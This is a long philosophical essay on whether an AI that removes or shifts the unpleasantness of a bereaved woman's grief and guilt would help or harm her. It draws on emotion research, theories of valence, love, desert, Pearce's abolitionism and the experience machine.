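Parr and colleagues found that all three matter. Expectations accounted for about 50% of the pattern in the ratings, the other picture for 24%, and the reward itself for 18%. In a second experiment with 191 people, however, the reward accounted for 71%, the other picture for 9% and expectations for 4%. The second experiment used a different task and asked people how a choice or its outcome made them feel, rather than how they felt in general. The researchers had expected the new question to draw attention to the reward.

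So we can't yet say how much of a shift would last. The experiments also used small bets, and people may get used to winning two dollars faster than to a sister's death. Depression can last for years, and Jo Cameron seems to have been content all her life, so the level of a feeling must be able to persist in some people.

Their third experiment, with 421 participants, gives an AI more evidence because it separated feelings from winnings. Before each choice, a box showed a win or loss of $2, and half the time people got that amount instead of their picture's payout, which was a win or loss of at most five cents. Someone who had just missed a $2 win was less pleased with five cents than someone who had just escaped a $2 loss. People later preferred pictures that had paid more, but also pictures that had happened to come with better feelings. So feelings affected people's choices in ways that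 money alone can't explain, though those choices show only that one picture felt better than the other.

### Starting from other mammals

If behaviour isn't enough, an AI needs some initial idea of what people value. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest basing it on emotions that humans share with other mammals. They use seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay think human values consist of these systems, human thought, and several thousand years of culture.

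An AI with a better starting point needs fewer examples, so it makes fewer mistakes while it learns. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that knows the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that started out knowing about care would be less likely to cook the pet. Knowing that fear is unpleasant would also rule out the perverse explanation that people flee from bears because they like being frightened.

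Researchers disagree about the science behind the list. Some, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, think people mostly construct emotions from social experience rather than inherit them. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) acknowledge this view in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* and call for attempts to replicate the main findings before anyone builds an AI on them.

Even if the list is right, it doesn't settle what an AI should do about fear. Sarma and Hay describe fear as a negative state that an animal "would prefer not to be in" and that makes it freeze or flee. An AI that reads fear as a sign that people value safety will keep them away from bears and may leave the fear alone. If it instead reads fear as a feeling people want to be rid of, it could satisfy the same value by stopping the fear, even while the bear is still there. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology,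 and AI Safety*, list fear among the "internal reward systems" shared by all mammals. That description could encourage the second reading.

Grief is just as ambiguous. Sarma and Hay describe it as a pain that drives animals towards one another. Ana's grief can't reunite her with her sister, but it may lead her to seek out her nephew. An AI could give her company or remove the pain of lacking it.

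They also discuss a distinction from negotiation between what people ask for and what they really want. Two friends who ask for Indian and Italian food may really want spices and noodles, in which case Thai food suits them both. In the same way, Ana's wish not to be afraid may really be a wish to be safe or a wish not to feel fear. In ordinary life the two go together, because the usual way to stop being afraid is to get away from the danger. Her past choices can't show which she wants, because nobody has ever offered her one without the other.

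### Asking her and scanning her

An AI could ask Ana how she feels. It could learn something from her answer that it can't learn from her visits, because calling a feeling "good" or "bad" places it above or below zero. But Parr and colleagues' results suggest that "How are you?" and "How did the visit make you feel?" may measure different things. Ana may also adjust her words to her circumstances. If all her feelings moved up by 100, she might still call the worst of them terrible, just as people who move to a hot country start to call a mild day cold.

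What Ana says is also part of her behaviour. If she behaves exactly as before, she still says it hurts, and the AI has to decide whether to believe her. If she says it has stopped hurting, her behaviour has changed. An AI that can alter her feelings might also alter her answers, even by accident.

Brain measurements could help when people's answers don't match their feelings. But Rainville's group could link activity in the anterior cingulate to unpleasantness only because volunteers had told them how they felt, so any errors in those reports would carry over into the interpretation of a scan. Scans can also mislead when a brain is unusual. Roger, for example, still suffered despite having almost no anterior cingulate. An AI that had just altered Ana's brain would face the same problem, because it would have changed the part it needed to measure.

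The best evidence would come from several imperfect measures that are unlikely to all be wrong at once. Before and after the change, the AI could ask Ana how she felt, offer her the chance to sleep through an afternoon, and measure activity in her brain's system for harm. If she said she felt better, stopped taking the naps and showed less activity in that system, the AI could reasonably conclude that the hurt had eased. It should doubt that it had helped if she said she felt better but still slept through every afternoon she could.

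## Is grief or guilt that does not hurt still grief or guilt?

Suppose the AI has worked by every measure, and Ana's brother asks her whether she is still grieving. She visits the grave, cries there and thinks about her sister every day, but none of it hurts. If grief has to hurt, she is no longer grieving.

Philosophers who insist that grief or guilt must hurt often think that the hurt is part of loving someone or of facing up to a wrong. If they are right, Ana has lost something important, whatever we call her new state.

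### Must an emotion feel good or bad?

On some theories, a state without valence is not an emotion. Prinz, in *Gut Reactions* (2004), divides an emotion into two parts. One is a perception of bodily changes that also represents the person's situation, so feeling a tight chest can represent a loss. The other is a *valence marker*, an inner signal meaning "more of this" or "less of this". On this view, Ana without the marker would still register her loss through her body, but she would no longer have an emotion. Charland (2005), in *The Heat of Emotion*, proposes valence as the most promising way to distinguish emotion from mere thought. By that test, Ana's painless grief is a thought rather than an emotion.

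Both theories require emotions to be positive or negative. Robert Solomon and Lori Stone argued in 2002 that this is not a single distinction, because "positive" and "negative" cover several contrasts, such as pleasant or painful, healthy or harmful, and virtuous or vicious. A man who rages at his neighbour may enjoy it while raising his own blood pressure and behaving badly. Colombetti adds that even one aspect of an emotion may not be simply positive or negative. On a good Sunday, for example, Ana's feelings at the grave might have been bitter and tender at once.

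This criticism weakens the argument that painless grief is impossible by definition. If grief has no single defining sign, grief without the hurt may just be an unusual kind of grief. But the hurt can still matter a great deal, even if it is only one ingredient of a mixed emotion.

### What the hurt might be

How much Ana loses also depends on what unpleasantness is. In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) thinks it is the same thing in pains, moods and emotions. It may be an intrinsic quality of experience, a raw feel. Or, as he prefers, it may be a *nonconceptual representation of value*, which presents something as bad without using the concept "bad", much as a baby can see that a ball is red without having the concept "red".

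In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019) think instead that an experience's valence is a command about that same experience. The command is "More of me!" if the experience is pleasant and "Less of me!" if it is unpleasant. *Loopy regulations* gives the example of morning coffee, where the pleasure of the first sip motivates you to take another, which brings more of that pleasure.

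If the hurt is a raw feel, Ana can lose it without losing any information about her sister. If Carruthers is right, she also loses one of the ways her mind represents the death as bad, though she still believes it is bad.

Carruthers's account raises an even bigger problem for Pearce's shift, which would move Ana's grief from −40 to +60. On this account, feeling good or bad is the same thing as representing something as good or bad, so a feeling at +60 would represent her sister's death as very good. Pearce might reply that the whole scale has moved, so +60 now stands for a terrible loss, just as 32 stands for freezing once we relabel a thermometer in Fahrenheit. But if +60 represented a terrible loss, it would feel terrible, and the shift would not have made Ana's grief any less unpleasant.

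Barlassina and Khan Hayward's theory is more favourable to the AI. If the hurt of grief is a command to have less of that hurt, then the hurt isn't about Ana's sister, and an AI that stops it carries out the command. Without the hurt, Ana might even find it easier to look at photographs, since people often obey such a command by changing the subject or having a drink. Other philosophers agree that unpleasantness is a command but think it concerns the world, so the pain of a burn is a command to deal with the burn. Grief is a difficult case for their view, because nobody can do anything about a death.

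Feelings that people seem to enjoy are a useful test of whether fear and grief must be unpleasant. People queue to be frightened on roller coasters, which suggests that fear can be pleasant. But the riders may be enjoying the relief afterwards, or they may not be fully afraid because they know the ride is safe. They may also enjoy the unpleasantness itself. Carlsson makes a similar point about guilt in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, where a "moral masochist" who takes pleasure in guilt still suffers but enjoys the suffering. These replies could explain away almost any counterexample, so the claim that fear is always unpleasant looks more like a definition of fear than a discovery about it.

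Grief can attract people too. In *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, Cholbi (2018) quotes Augustine, who wrote after the death of a childhood friend that he "had no delight but in tears". In *Finding the Good in Grief*, Cholbi argues that such pains are real, and are neither masochistic pleasures nor something mourners endure for the sake of a later benefit. Augustine also wrote that the things he and his friend had done together became "sheer torment", so his grief was painful. If his delight in tears depended on that torment, an AI that removed the torment might also remove the delight.

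### The argument from love

The strongest argument that the AI betrays Ana starts from what it is to value someone. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that valuing something takes more than believing it is good. We must also be prone to various emotions about it, see those emotions as merited, and see reasons to act for its sake. Niko Kolodny similarly argues that a lover is emotionally vulnerable and thinks the relationship justifies this vulnerability. Bennett Helm holds that caring consists in a pattern of emotions. If Ana fears for her sick sister, consistency commits her to relief if her sister recovers and grief if she dies.

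Applied to Ana, the argument is:

1. To value a person is partly to be prone to distress at losing them.
2. Distress is unpleasant by its nature.
3. After the change, Ana is not prone to anything unpleasant about losing her sister.
4. So Ana now lacks part of what it is to value her sister.

According to this argument, removing the pain from Ana's grief weakens her attachment. This is different from taking painless grief as a sign of weak love. If a widower shrugs at the funeral, his friends may suspect that he never loved his wife much, but nobody could suspect this of Ana, because she was in agony until the AI intervened. Klein and Bain think that patients with asymbolia don't mind injuries because they have stopped caring about their bodies. In the argument about Ana, the order is reversed, and she cares less because she has stopped hurting.

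Whether the third premise is true depends on how the AI works. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped. If the AI blocks each pang as it arises, Ana is likewise still prone to distress, and her hurt would return if someone switched the AI off. If the AI has permanently rewired her brain, she is no longer prone to it. So her attachment may stay intact if the AI could lift the block, but it may not if the change is permanent.

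The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because on Scheffler's account valuing has many parts, and Ana keeps most of them. She is proud when her sister's son passes an exam, she sees reasons to look after him, and she may still think that her sister's death deserves tears that hurt. Spending time together is part of friendship, but two people can remain close friends after one of them emigrates. To show betrayal, the argument also needs the premise that proneness to distress is a central part of love.

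### How quickly people recover

Research on widowed people, reviewed by Moller (2007) in *Love and Death*, suggests that love is less closely tied to lasting distress than this argument implies. In one study, bereavement significantly affected symptoms of depression only at two months after the death. In another, nearly half of the participants never became even mildly depressed. About one in ten bereaved people feel dramatically better than they did before the death. If anything, these surveys probably overstate grief, because people expect mourners to suffer and like them more when they show it. But some mourners never recover, and the risk of dying rises after a husband or wife dies. The research also covers only people who lost a spouse, most of them elderly, so we can't be sure that the same holds for sisters.

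Moller argues that people who recover quickly from losing a spouse can still have loved them, since they made sacrifices for their spouses and felt pain at even their minor misfortunes. He is answering the worry that most people don't love their spouses very much. He quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote that a person who cares about something "makes himself vulnerable to losses". Moller compares the bereaved to academics who fail to get tenure, a permanent post. The academics expect to be miserable for years but recover within months, though they cared about tenure very much. Something in us adapts after a loss and separates the distress from the caring.

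If Moller is right, the first premise is true only if it means that people who love someone are prone to *some* distress for *some* time. The timing of the AI's change therefore matters a great deal. If it acts six months after the death, it may only speed up what usually happens anyway, as Menand's pill would. If it acts on the day of the funeral, Ana starts to resemble the people Moller calls the Super-resilient. He imagines them as people who would risk their lives for their spouses, but who shrug and check what is on television when a spouse dies in front of them.

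Most people find the Super-resilient disturbing, and Moller takes this as evidence that even our own resilience has costs. One cost is that we turn out to be less important to each other than we thought. A baseball player is important to his team if it does much worse without him. By that measure, a husband whose wife is as happy as ever soon after his death was less important to her than he hoped. In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Aaron Smuts instead thinks we are dismayed by the prospect of no longer caring about the person at all.

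Neither worry applies very clearly to Ana. Unlike the Super-resilient, who watch television, she arranges her week around her sister. Moller's measure of importance also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without the AI, Ana would have been devastated, which is good evidence of how much her sister mattered to her.

Moller's other concern, that someone who stops hurting can no longer fully take in what they have lost, is harder to dismiss. He thinks emotions are part of how people perceive value. He quotes Proust, who says we dread losing the people we love, but dread even more not feeling that loss as pain. Moller also cites patients with emotional disorders who do badly at gambling games because bad outcomes no longer seem bad to them.

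But those patients make poor choices, unlike Ana. Moller also accepts that reasoning can help people recognise value, and leaves open whether judgements of value cause emotions or emotions cause the judgements. If the appraisal comes first, as Carruthers thinks, Ana can understand how bad the death is before any hurt begins. She would still lose whatever the hurt adds to that understanding, which is hard to describe. Perhaps it is like the difference between knowing that a friend is in pain and seeing the pain in her face.

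### Does a death deserve to hurt?

Another argument for keeping the hurt relies on the idea of a *fitting* emotion, one that its object merits, as danger merits fear. Benbaji (2018) argues that bodily pain, such as a headache, gives us a reason to get rid of it, but grief does not. This is because the loss of someone we love gives us a reason to feel grief, including its painfulness.

This would make a pill for grief much harder to justify than one for a headache. But Ana's sister will still be dead in fifty years. If her death merits the same hurt for as long as the loss lasts, the only people who grieve properly are those Moller calls the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as deeply after fifty years as after half an hour. They never remarry, and they are extremely unhappy. Moller thinks we should respect what they see in their losses, but he does not suggest that anyone should want to live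 like them.

Even if grief is fitting, Ana need not go on feeling it, just as a person need not laugh at every funny joke. Her sister's death is one reason to grieve, but she may have better reasons to feel less grief, such as a nephew who needs her to be well.

Cholbi asks what grief is for. Following Wittgenstein, he notes that it makes sense to say "For a moment I felt intense pain" but not "For a moment I felt intense grief". Grief is a process that can include anger, anxiety and even joy. He thinks that grieving people attend to a relationship that death has changed and work out how to continue it. The benefit is self-knowledge. For example, a doctor whose mother was also a doctor may realise after her death that he chose medicine to please her. He may then leave the profession, or decide that it was a good choice made for a bad reason.

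Cholbi says that suffering is "no doubt" an essential part of grief, but he finds no regular connection between suffering and self-knowledge. Some mourners learn a great deal with little distress. Others feel the distress without attending to the relationship, which he calls *quasi-grief*. Ana attends to the relationship without the distress. If grief is valuable for the reason Cholbi gives, she seems to be doing better than people in quasi-grief.

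Ana may still miss some of what she could learn from grief. Cholbi thinks that mourners learn what they value partly by noticing which losses hurt most. Ana might have discovered that walking past the swimming pool where she and her sister spent their summers hurt far more than clearing out the house. Removal would take away that evidence, but a shift would preserve it. So a shift is better than removal on Cholbi's account, but worse on Carruthers's.

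Love might also consist of attention and action alone, in which case the first premise of the argument from love is false. Imagine a woman who nurses her father for ten years and is calm when he dies, and a brother who sobs down the phone but never visits. Most of us would say that she loved their father better. This shows that deeds count for more than distress, but distress might still count for something. To test whether it does, we would have to compare two equally devoted daughters, only one of whom was heartbroken, and people will probably disagree about whether she loved him more. Parents often tell their children not to be sad when they die, but many would be hurt to learn that their children wouldn't be.

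### Guilt that does not hurt

Guilt raises a further problem because someone else may be owed it. Suppose Ana quarrelled with her sister about money and stayed away from the hospital in the last week, leaving her nephew to sit there alone. She knows this was wrong, and she apologises to him and makes it up to him, but the AI has removed the hurt from her guilt.

Carlsson holds that "if it doesn't hurt, it isn't guilt", and hopes that this claim needs no defence. He accepts that Ana could believe she had acted badly without being pained by the thought, but says that this belief would not be guilt. His claim fits ordinary guilt, but ordinary guilt also always comes with a heartbeat, and we can't learn from ordinary cases which of their features are essential.

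More importantly, Clarke (2016) argues that a blameworthy person deserves to feel guilty, at the right time and to the right extent, and that there is some justice in her doing so. Carlsson goes further and says that being blameworthy *is* deserving to feel guilty. In his example, John and Paul commit similar crimes without excuse, and people scold them both. John is tormented by guilt, while Paul shrugs it off. Carlsson thinks Paul has not got what he deserves, because wrongdoers deserve the pain of recognising what they have done, not merely a scolding.

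However, Paul lacks more than pain, since he hardly cares what he did. The same problem affects an example that Carlsson takes from Gideon Rosen, in which a wrongdoer cheerfully promises to do better next time. Such an apology would annoy anyone, but perhaps because it is cheerful rather than because it is painless. Ana's apology may lack something, but it can be serious. She could tell her nephew gravely and accurately what she did and why it was wrong, and then spend her holiday money on his college fees.

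Philosophers disagree about whether painless guilt lacks anything. Erin Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, argues that blame can call for a wrongdoer to correct her fault or make amends to the victim, without implying that she should suffer. On this view, Ana has done what blame calls for. McKenna (2019), in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, argues instead that the harm in deserved blame can be good in itself, not just for its results. If you would press a button that made Ana's guilt hurt without changing anything else she thinks or does, you believe that she deserves the pain. Otherwise, you probably value guilt because it leads people to recognise and repair what they have done.

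Even people who press this argument should accept that it has limits. If Ana missed her sister's death only because her train broke down, she did nothing wrong and deserves no guilt, however much she feels. Carlsson thinks people deserve guilt only for what they could control, directly or indirectly. An AI that removed Ana's guilt would not take away anything that justice requires.

Ana's nephew may want to know that she felt terrible, even if he doesn't care about theories of desert. In his introduction to *Self-Blame and Moral Responsibility*, Carlsson notes that people typically consider self-blame a condition of forgiveness. If an AI removed the unpleasantness of Ana's guilt but left her behaviour exactly as it was, she would still tell her nephew "I feel awful about it", which would no longer be true. He might then forgive her because of a feeling she doesn't have. She could honestly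 say "I was wrong, and I'm going to put it right", and he could decide whether that was enough, but then her behaviour would have changed.

### Lady Macbeth's pill

The President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by advisers to the US government, warns about drugs that would take the sting out of people's memories of their own wrongs. Its main example is Lady Macbeth, who helps to plan a murder and is then tormented by guilt. If a doctor cured her torment, she would still be a murderess, but she would no longer have her conscience. The Council worries that a criminal might take such a drug after one crime and before the next. Leon Kass, its former chairman, called this kind of drug a "morning-after pill" for remorse and guilt, according to Reason's *Is Erasing Horror Immoral?*

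The Council bases its warning on the claim that people's opinions of an event depend partly on how they feel when they remember it. In its example, someone who sees a murder and takes a drug so that the memory won't hurt may come to think that the murder "wasn't so terrible". If this also happened to wrongdoers, Ana might gradually come to believe that staying away from the hospital was a small thing.

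The drug experiments that the Council describes didn't test whether people who remember a wrong clearly, but without pain, judge it less harshly. In one, Larry Cahill and colleagues showed people slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, people who had taken a placebo remembered the tragic story in more detail than the dull one. People who had taken the beta-blocker propranolol found the tragic story just as sad at the time, but later remembered it no better than the dull one. In another, emergency patients who took propranolol after a trauma had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress a month later, but not after three months. The players who felt less guilt and then made meaner offers are closer to what the Council fears, though reappraisal may have changed their opinions as well as their feelings.

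Lady Macbeth is also a weak example of the value of painful guilt. Her guilt makes her sleepwalk and scrub at imaginary blood, and it does nothing for the families of the dead. If a drug had calmed her enough to confess, it would have served justice better than her torment did. The Council itself welcomes such drugs for people whose memories have crippled them.

Its example of the criminal between crimes is more persuasive, because it concerns what people expect. If Ana knows her guilt will never hurt, she loses one reason not to wrong her nephew again, so promising her that all future guilt will be painless would be riskier than removing the pain once, after the event. The risk is smallest if the AI waits until she has apologised, made amends and received his forgiveness. By then, the only reason for her guilt to keep hurting would be that she still deserved it, and even Clarke thinks people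 deserve guilt only to the right extent and at the right time.

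## Would a life without unpleasant feelings be better?

So far the AI has changed only Ana's grief or her guilt, but Pearce wants to change every unpleasant feeling, in everyone, permanently. His proposal needs its own defence, because a person could welcome relief from grief over one terrible loss and still refuse a life in which nothing could hurt.

### Pearce's programme

In HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a text based on his talks, Pearce argues that unpleasant feelings exist because they once made people behave in ways that spread their genes. Jealousy, for example, may have helped our ancestors keep their mates without making anybody's life better. He doubts that wealth, peace or good medicine can solve the problem, because each person's mood tends to drift back to a partly inherited set-point. He therefore wants to change the biology, mainly by changing genes.

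One objection is that people need bad feelings to know when something is wrong. Pearce replies that they only need to feel differences. If a teacher's marks run from 60 to 100, pupils can still tell a poor essay from a good one. For the same reason he is wary of *wireheading*, the constant stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through electrodes. Wireheads feel equally wonderful whatever happens, so they can't learn anything from their feelings, and he adds that they wouldn't want to raise children. His model is the small number of people who are always very happy by ordinary standards but happier on some days than on others, and who still respond sensibly to events. Under his proposal, guilt and anxiety would survive as dips in wellbeing that serve the same purpose without the "nasty raw feels".

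He also promises people could keep their preferences. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still do so if both sounded far better than they do now. This is why he thinks people with almost any values could accept his proposal.

The Mozart example works because the preference is between two things that both move up by the same amount. But Ana may care about the level itself, and want to feel bad rather than good about her sister's death. A shift could leave her with that preference but couldn't satisfy it. Raising every feeling can also change her other choices when they affect how long a life lasts.

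Pearce doesn't expect preferences to stay as they are. In the 2007 talk he says he would like many of them to change, and gives Genghis Khan's delight in burning his enemies' cities as an example. In a 2025 interview he called the promise that people can keep their values "the homely story I tell a conservative audience". He expects life to change beyond anything we can imagine, so people who accept his proposal because of that promise may not get what they agreed to.

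Pearce (2026) argues that suffering does nothing that a painless substitute couldn't do in principle, and that its biological causes are accidents of evolution that we can edit. He concludes that abolishing suffering is both achievable and obligatory. However, nobody has yet built the substitute. His main evidence that people can manage without suffering is Jo Cameron, but she often burns herself. The obligation doesn't follow from the premises either, because our sense of humour is also an accident of evolution and nobody has a duty to edit it out.

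To establish an obligation to remove suffering, Pearce needs to show that suffering is bad and that nothing valuable would be lost with it. For the first, he asks us to imagine a hand on a hot stove. The person in agony needs no argument that it is bad, and if it is bad for them, it is bad for anyone. This argument is convincing for the stove but less so for the ache that Ana feels at the grave, which she might not want to lose.

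### Yudkowsky's hesitation

In *Serious Stories*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses fiction to consider whether a life in which everything went right would be excruciating to live. He observes that almost every great story is about people in pain, and that nobody seems to want to live in the utopias that writers invent. As a child he couldn't write fiction because he kept letting things go well for his characters. Some successful authors return to this habit late in their careers, and he finds the results excruciating to read.

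He acknowledges that this evidence is weak. Few of us feel that our lives are empty without the dangers characters face, such as being shot at by assassins, so good stories and good lives must differ. Stories may need only effort, not pain. Or pain may hold readers because intense pain is so much easier to produce than intense pleasure. A kick can cause terrible pain in a second, whereas an equally intense pleasure would take hours of skilled work, if it is possible at all. If intensity is what holds readers, we might do better to strengthen pleasure than to preserve pain.

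Another worry is that if we abolished pain, the mildest pleasure would come to feel like agony. George Orwell suspected that people can imagine happiness only as relief from something. Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could keep mild pleasures from becoming agonizing, and points out that people born unable to feel pain don't seem to find small pleasures unbearable. But those people can still be bored, lonely or bereaved, so they still have unpleasant feelings to compare small pleasures with.

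He thinks Pearce is very probably right that the technology is possible, and he sees no reason to believe that the present amount of pain is exactly right. But he is too cautious about altering human nature to agree with Pearce. A mind contains many drives that conflict and balance one another, and he doesn't know how many large pieces we could delete before it collapsed into something simpler, such as a machine for maximising pleasure. He leans towards removing only the pain that destroys people. Other pain, such as heartbreak, would remain, but people would be made stronger so that it was less frightening.

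He then doubts this too, because he hasn't lived both ways and may just be afraid of the bigger change. Children who grew up in his milder world might see heartbreak as we see smallpox, and abolish heartbreak too. When asked whether there is any point in delaying that last step, he says he doesn't know.

Most of Yudkowsky's caution concerns risk. If an AI could make small changes, watch what happened and undo them, the danger of a sudden collapse would shrink, and his case for stopping at heartbreak would be much weaker. Heartbreak might still be worth having even if removing it were safe, depending on what makes a life go well.

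### What theories of welfare imply

Philosophers use *welfare* for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Suppose again that Ana's grief is at −40, that removal would bring it to 0, that Pearce's shift would bring it to +60, and that neither would change her conduct.

For hedonists, removing the unpleasantness of Ana's grief improves it by 40 points and shifting it upward improves it by 100, minus any pleasure that depended on the hurt, such as Augustine's delight in tears. Hedonists also have no reason to stop at +60, since +160 would be better. Pearce, however, is a negative utilitarian, who thinks that preventing suffering is what matters and that happiness only breaks ties. By that standard, nearly all the moral gain comes from raising Ana to zero.

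On desire theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Many of Ana's desires are about the world, such as wanting her nephew to be happy, and neither change affects them. If she wants the hurt to stop, both changes help her. If she wants to go on hurting, both go against that desire, and a shift may be worse because it also makes her feel good about the death.

Some desire theorists add that an unpleasant sensation is just one that the person dislikes while having it. If so, removing the unpleasantness of Ana's ache is the same change as making her indifferent to it, and the AI could help her just as much by leaving the ache alone and making her stop disliking it. Anyone who thinks the ache would still be bad for her has a reason to reject this view.

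Hawkins gives another reason in *Subjectivists Should Say*. Newborn babies probably can't form the attitudes desire theorists have in mind, yet pain is plainly bad for them. She concludes that unpleasantness is bad in itself unless the person has a positive attitude towards it. People who love very spicy food or a massage that makes them ache may enjoy the unpleasantness itself, and then it is good for them. She calls this a *hybrid* theory because both the feeling and the attitude help determine what is good or bad for someone.

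Hawkins discusses only bodily sensations, so applying her view to grief extends it. Ana's hurt would be bad for her unless she valued it, so removing it would help her if she merely put up with it and harm her if she treasured it. A shift is riskier because, on the version of her view closest to a desire theory, only unpleasantness counts without the person's approval. The extra 60 points would therefore benefit Ana only if she liked feeling good about the loss.

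The hybrid view has an awkward consequence. Hawkins considers a massage that grows steadily more painful while the client enjoys it just as much, and thinks its value for the client doesn't change. By that reasoning, if Ana valued her grief just as much at −90 as at −40, the extra 50 points of hurt would do her no harm, which few people who watched her would believe.

The lists in *objective list* theories typically include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and many include pleasure. If Ana keeps her friends, knowledge and work, removal and a shift both leave her better off on such a list. The result changes if the list also includes feeling the right way about things.

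### Is it good to be pained by evil?

The philosopher Thomas Hurka starts with some basic goods and evils, including pleasure and pain, and adds rules about attitudes to them. In his theory, loving what is good and hating what is evil are themselves good, and loving what is evil is bad. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023), in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, cite him as one of many philosophers who have held such theories.

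The death of Ana's sister is an evil, so on Hurka's view it is good that it pains her. Her pain is also bad in itself, and his rules alone don't settle whether the good outweighs the bad. But they count heavily against a shift. If Ana's grief were at +60 and the good feeling were about the death, she would be taking pleasure in an evil, as people do when they gloat. Pearce could reply that she would merely be in good spirits while thinking about something terrible. This fails if Carruthers is right that a good feeling about something represents it as good.

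The best reply to Hurka draws on his own account of hatred, in which a person can hate an evil by wishing it weren't so, acting against it, or being pained by it. Without the unpleasantness, Ana would still give anything to have her sister back, and she would still do all she can for her nephew. A surgeon who desperately wishes that a patient had lived, and who changes her methods to save the next one, isn't indifferent to the death just because she sleeps soundly.

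Hurka's view looks stronger when nothing can be done. Suppose two people read about a massacre from 300 years ago. One is distressed and the other feels nothing, though both sincerely judge it to be an atrocity. Many of us think the first has responded better. But we may be assuming that the second doesn't much care, because in ordinary life people who feel nothing usually don't. We have little experience of people who care deeply without hurting, so it is hard to know how far to trust our reaction to them.

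In *Suffering and Virtue*, Michael Brady argues that people need suffering to be good. Fortitude and patience are ways of bearing suffering well, and compassion and remorse are partly forms of suffering. Without unpleasant feelings, Ana might have none of these virtues.

The best reply to the argument from fortitude is that we value fortitude because suffering exists. We admire firefighters, but nobody starts fires to create more firefighters. Pearce adds that people who grow after a trauma do so despite it, and that prolonged misery tends to make people helpless. He would leave difficulties in place for anyone who wants to be tested by them.

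Courage might even survive decoupling, because decoupling keeps the impulse to act. A soldier whose fear didn't hurt would still feel the urge to run and have to resist it. Resisting might be easier for him, and Brady could say that the soldier would therefore deserve less admiration, but the people he rescued would be just as safe.

Compassion is a harder problem for Pearce. He wants to increase people's empathy, yet sharing someone's pain usually hurts. This might not matter in the world he hopes for, where there would be hardly any pain to share. But during the transition, people who always felt wonderful would have to look after others who were still in agony. A patient might reasonably doubt that a nurse who felt this way understood how bad things were, even if she gave the right dose of morphine on time.

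LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield reject the assumption, shared by Hurka and the hedonists, that pain is bad in itself. They argue that pain is good when it helps people notice and avoid what is bad, and bad when it stops them from doing what is right. They think philosophers have missed this because the usual examples of terrible pain also involve terrible wrongs, which affect how we judge the pain.

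If they are right, removing Ana's hurt without changing her conduct would be neither good nor bad, because the hurt would have had no effects to judge it by. This is hard to accept. A paralysed patient might spend a night in agony that nobody notices and that changes nothing she could have done. Her night still seems very bad, and we can't be reacting to a wrong done to her, because nobody has wronged her.

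| View | Removal (−40 to 0) | Shift (−40 to +60) | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better | Better still | Whether any pleasures need the hurt |
| Desire satisfaction | Better if she wants relief, worse if she wants to hurt | The same, and worse still if she hates feeling good about the death | What Ana wants |
| Hawkins's hybrid view, extended to grief | Better unless she values the hurt | Adds to this only if she likes feeling good | Her attitude to the feeling |
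| Objective list with pleasure, friendship and knowledge | Better | Better still | Whether the other goods stay intact |
| Hurka's view | Less pain, but a poorer response to the death | Less pain, but a much poorer response | How much feeling counts beside wishing and acting |

### The experience machine

People often dismiss proposals like Pearce's by appealing to the experience machine. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined users floating in a tank while believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the usual argument is that contact with reality must be good in itself, because that best explains why most people refuse to use the machine.

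Decoupling is very different from the machine. In the machine, Ana would have false beliefs about almost everything and would no longer do anything, and her nephew would lose his aunt. After decoupling, she would still know that her sister is dead, visit the real grave and drive her nephew to his appointments, and only the way these things feel would change. So most of her reasons for refusing the machine are not reasons for refusing decoupling.

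Some philosophers have improved the test by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike, one lived in the real world and the other in the machine. This isolates the value of reality. We can isolate the value of feeling by imagining two Anas with the same beliefs, friends and actions, only one of whom hurts. If their lives are equally good, how life feels doesn't matter at all, which is hard to believe. Most people would presumably choose the painless life for a stranger if the hurt were a migraine. Anyone who chooses differently when the hurt is grief must think grief has some value that a migraine lacks.

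In the survey closest to this question, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill that greatly increased their pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. So contact with reality explains a good deal of the resistance to the machine, but nearly half of the participants still refused the pill, which preserves that contact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice about the pill as one between pleasure and having appropriate feelings. The pill is closer to shifting feelings upward than to removing unpleasant ones, because it adds pleasure instead of relieving pain.

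### How much of the refusal is habit?

Some refusals may come from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that this bias best explains why people refuse the machine. Felipe De Brigard tested the idea by telling students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave it.

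The often-reported finding that only 13% chose reality is misleading, because it represents three students out of 24, and the reality they were offered was a maximum-security prison. A fairer version left out the prison and stressed how unfamiliar the real life would be. In that version, 59% preferred to stay in the machine, which suggests that people care about more than contact with reality.

*Experience machine experiments* credits Basil Smith with another explanation. People may stay because they don't want to lose everyone they know, which may be rational. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks status quo bias and a dislike of risk may explain people's answers.

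Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias. When he gave students Nozick's original story, 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. When he asked others to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, 55% chose the machine, about 39 percentage points more than with the original story. But Weijers had changed several things at once, including the wording and whose life the students were deciding about.

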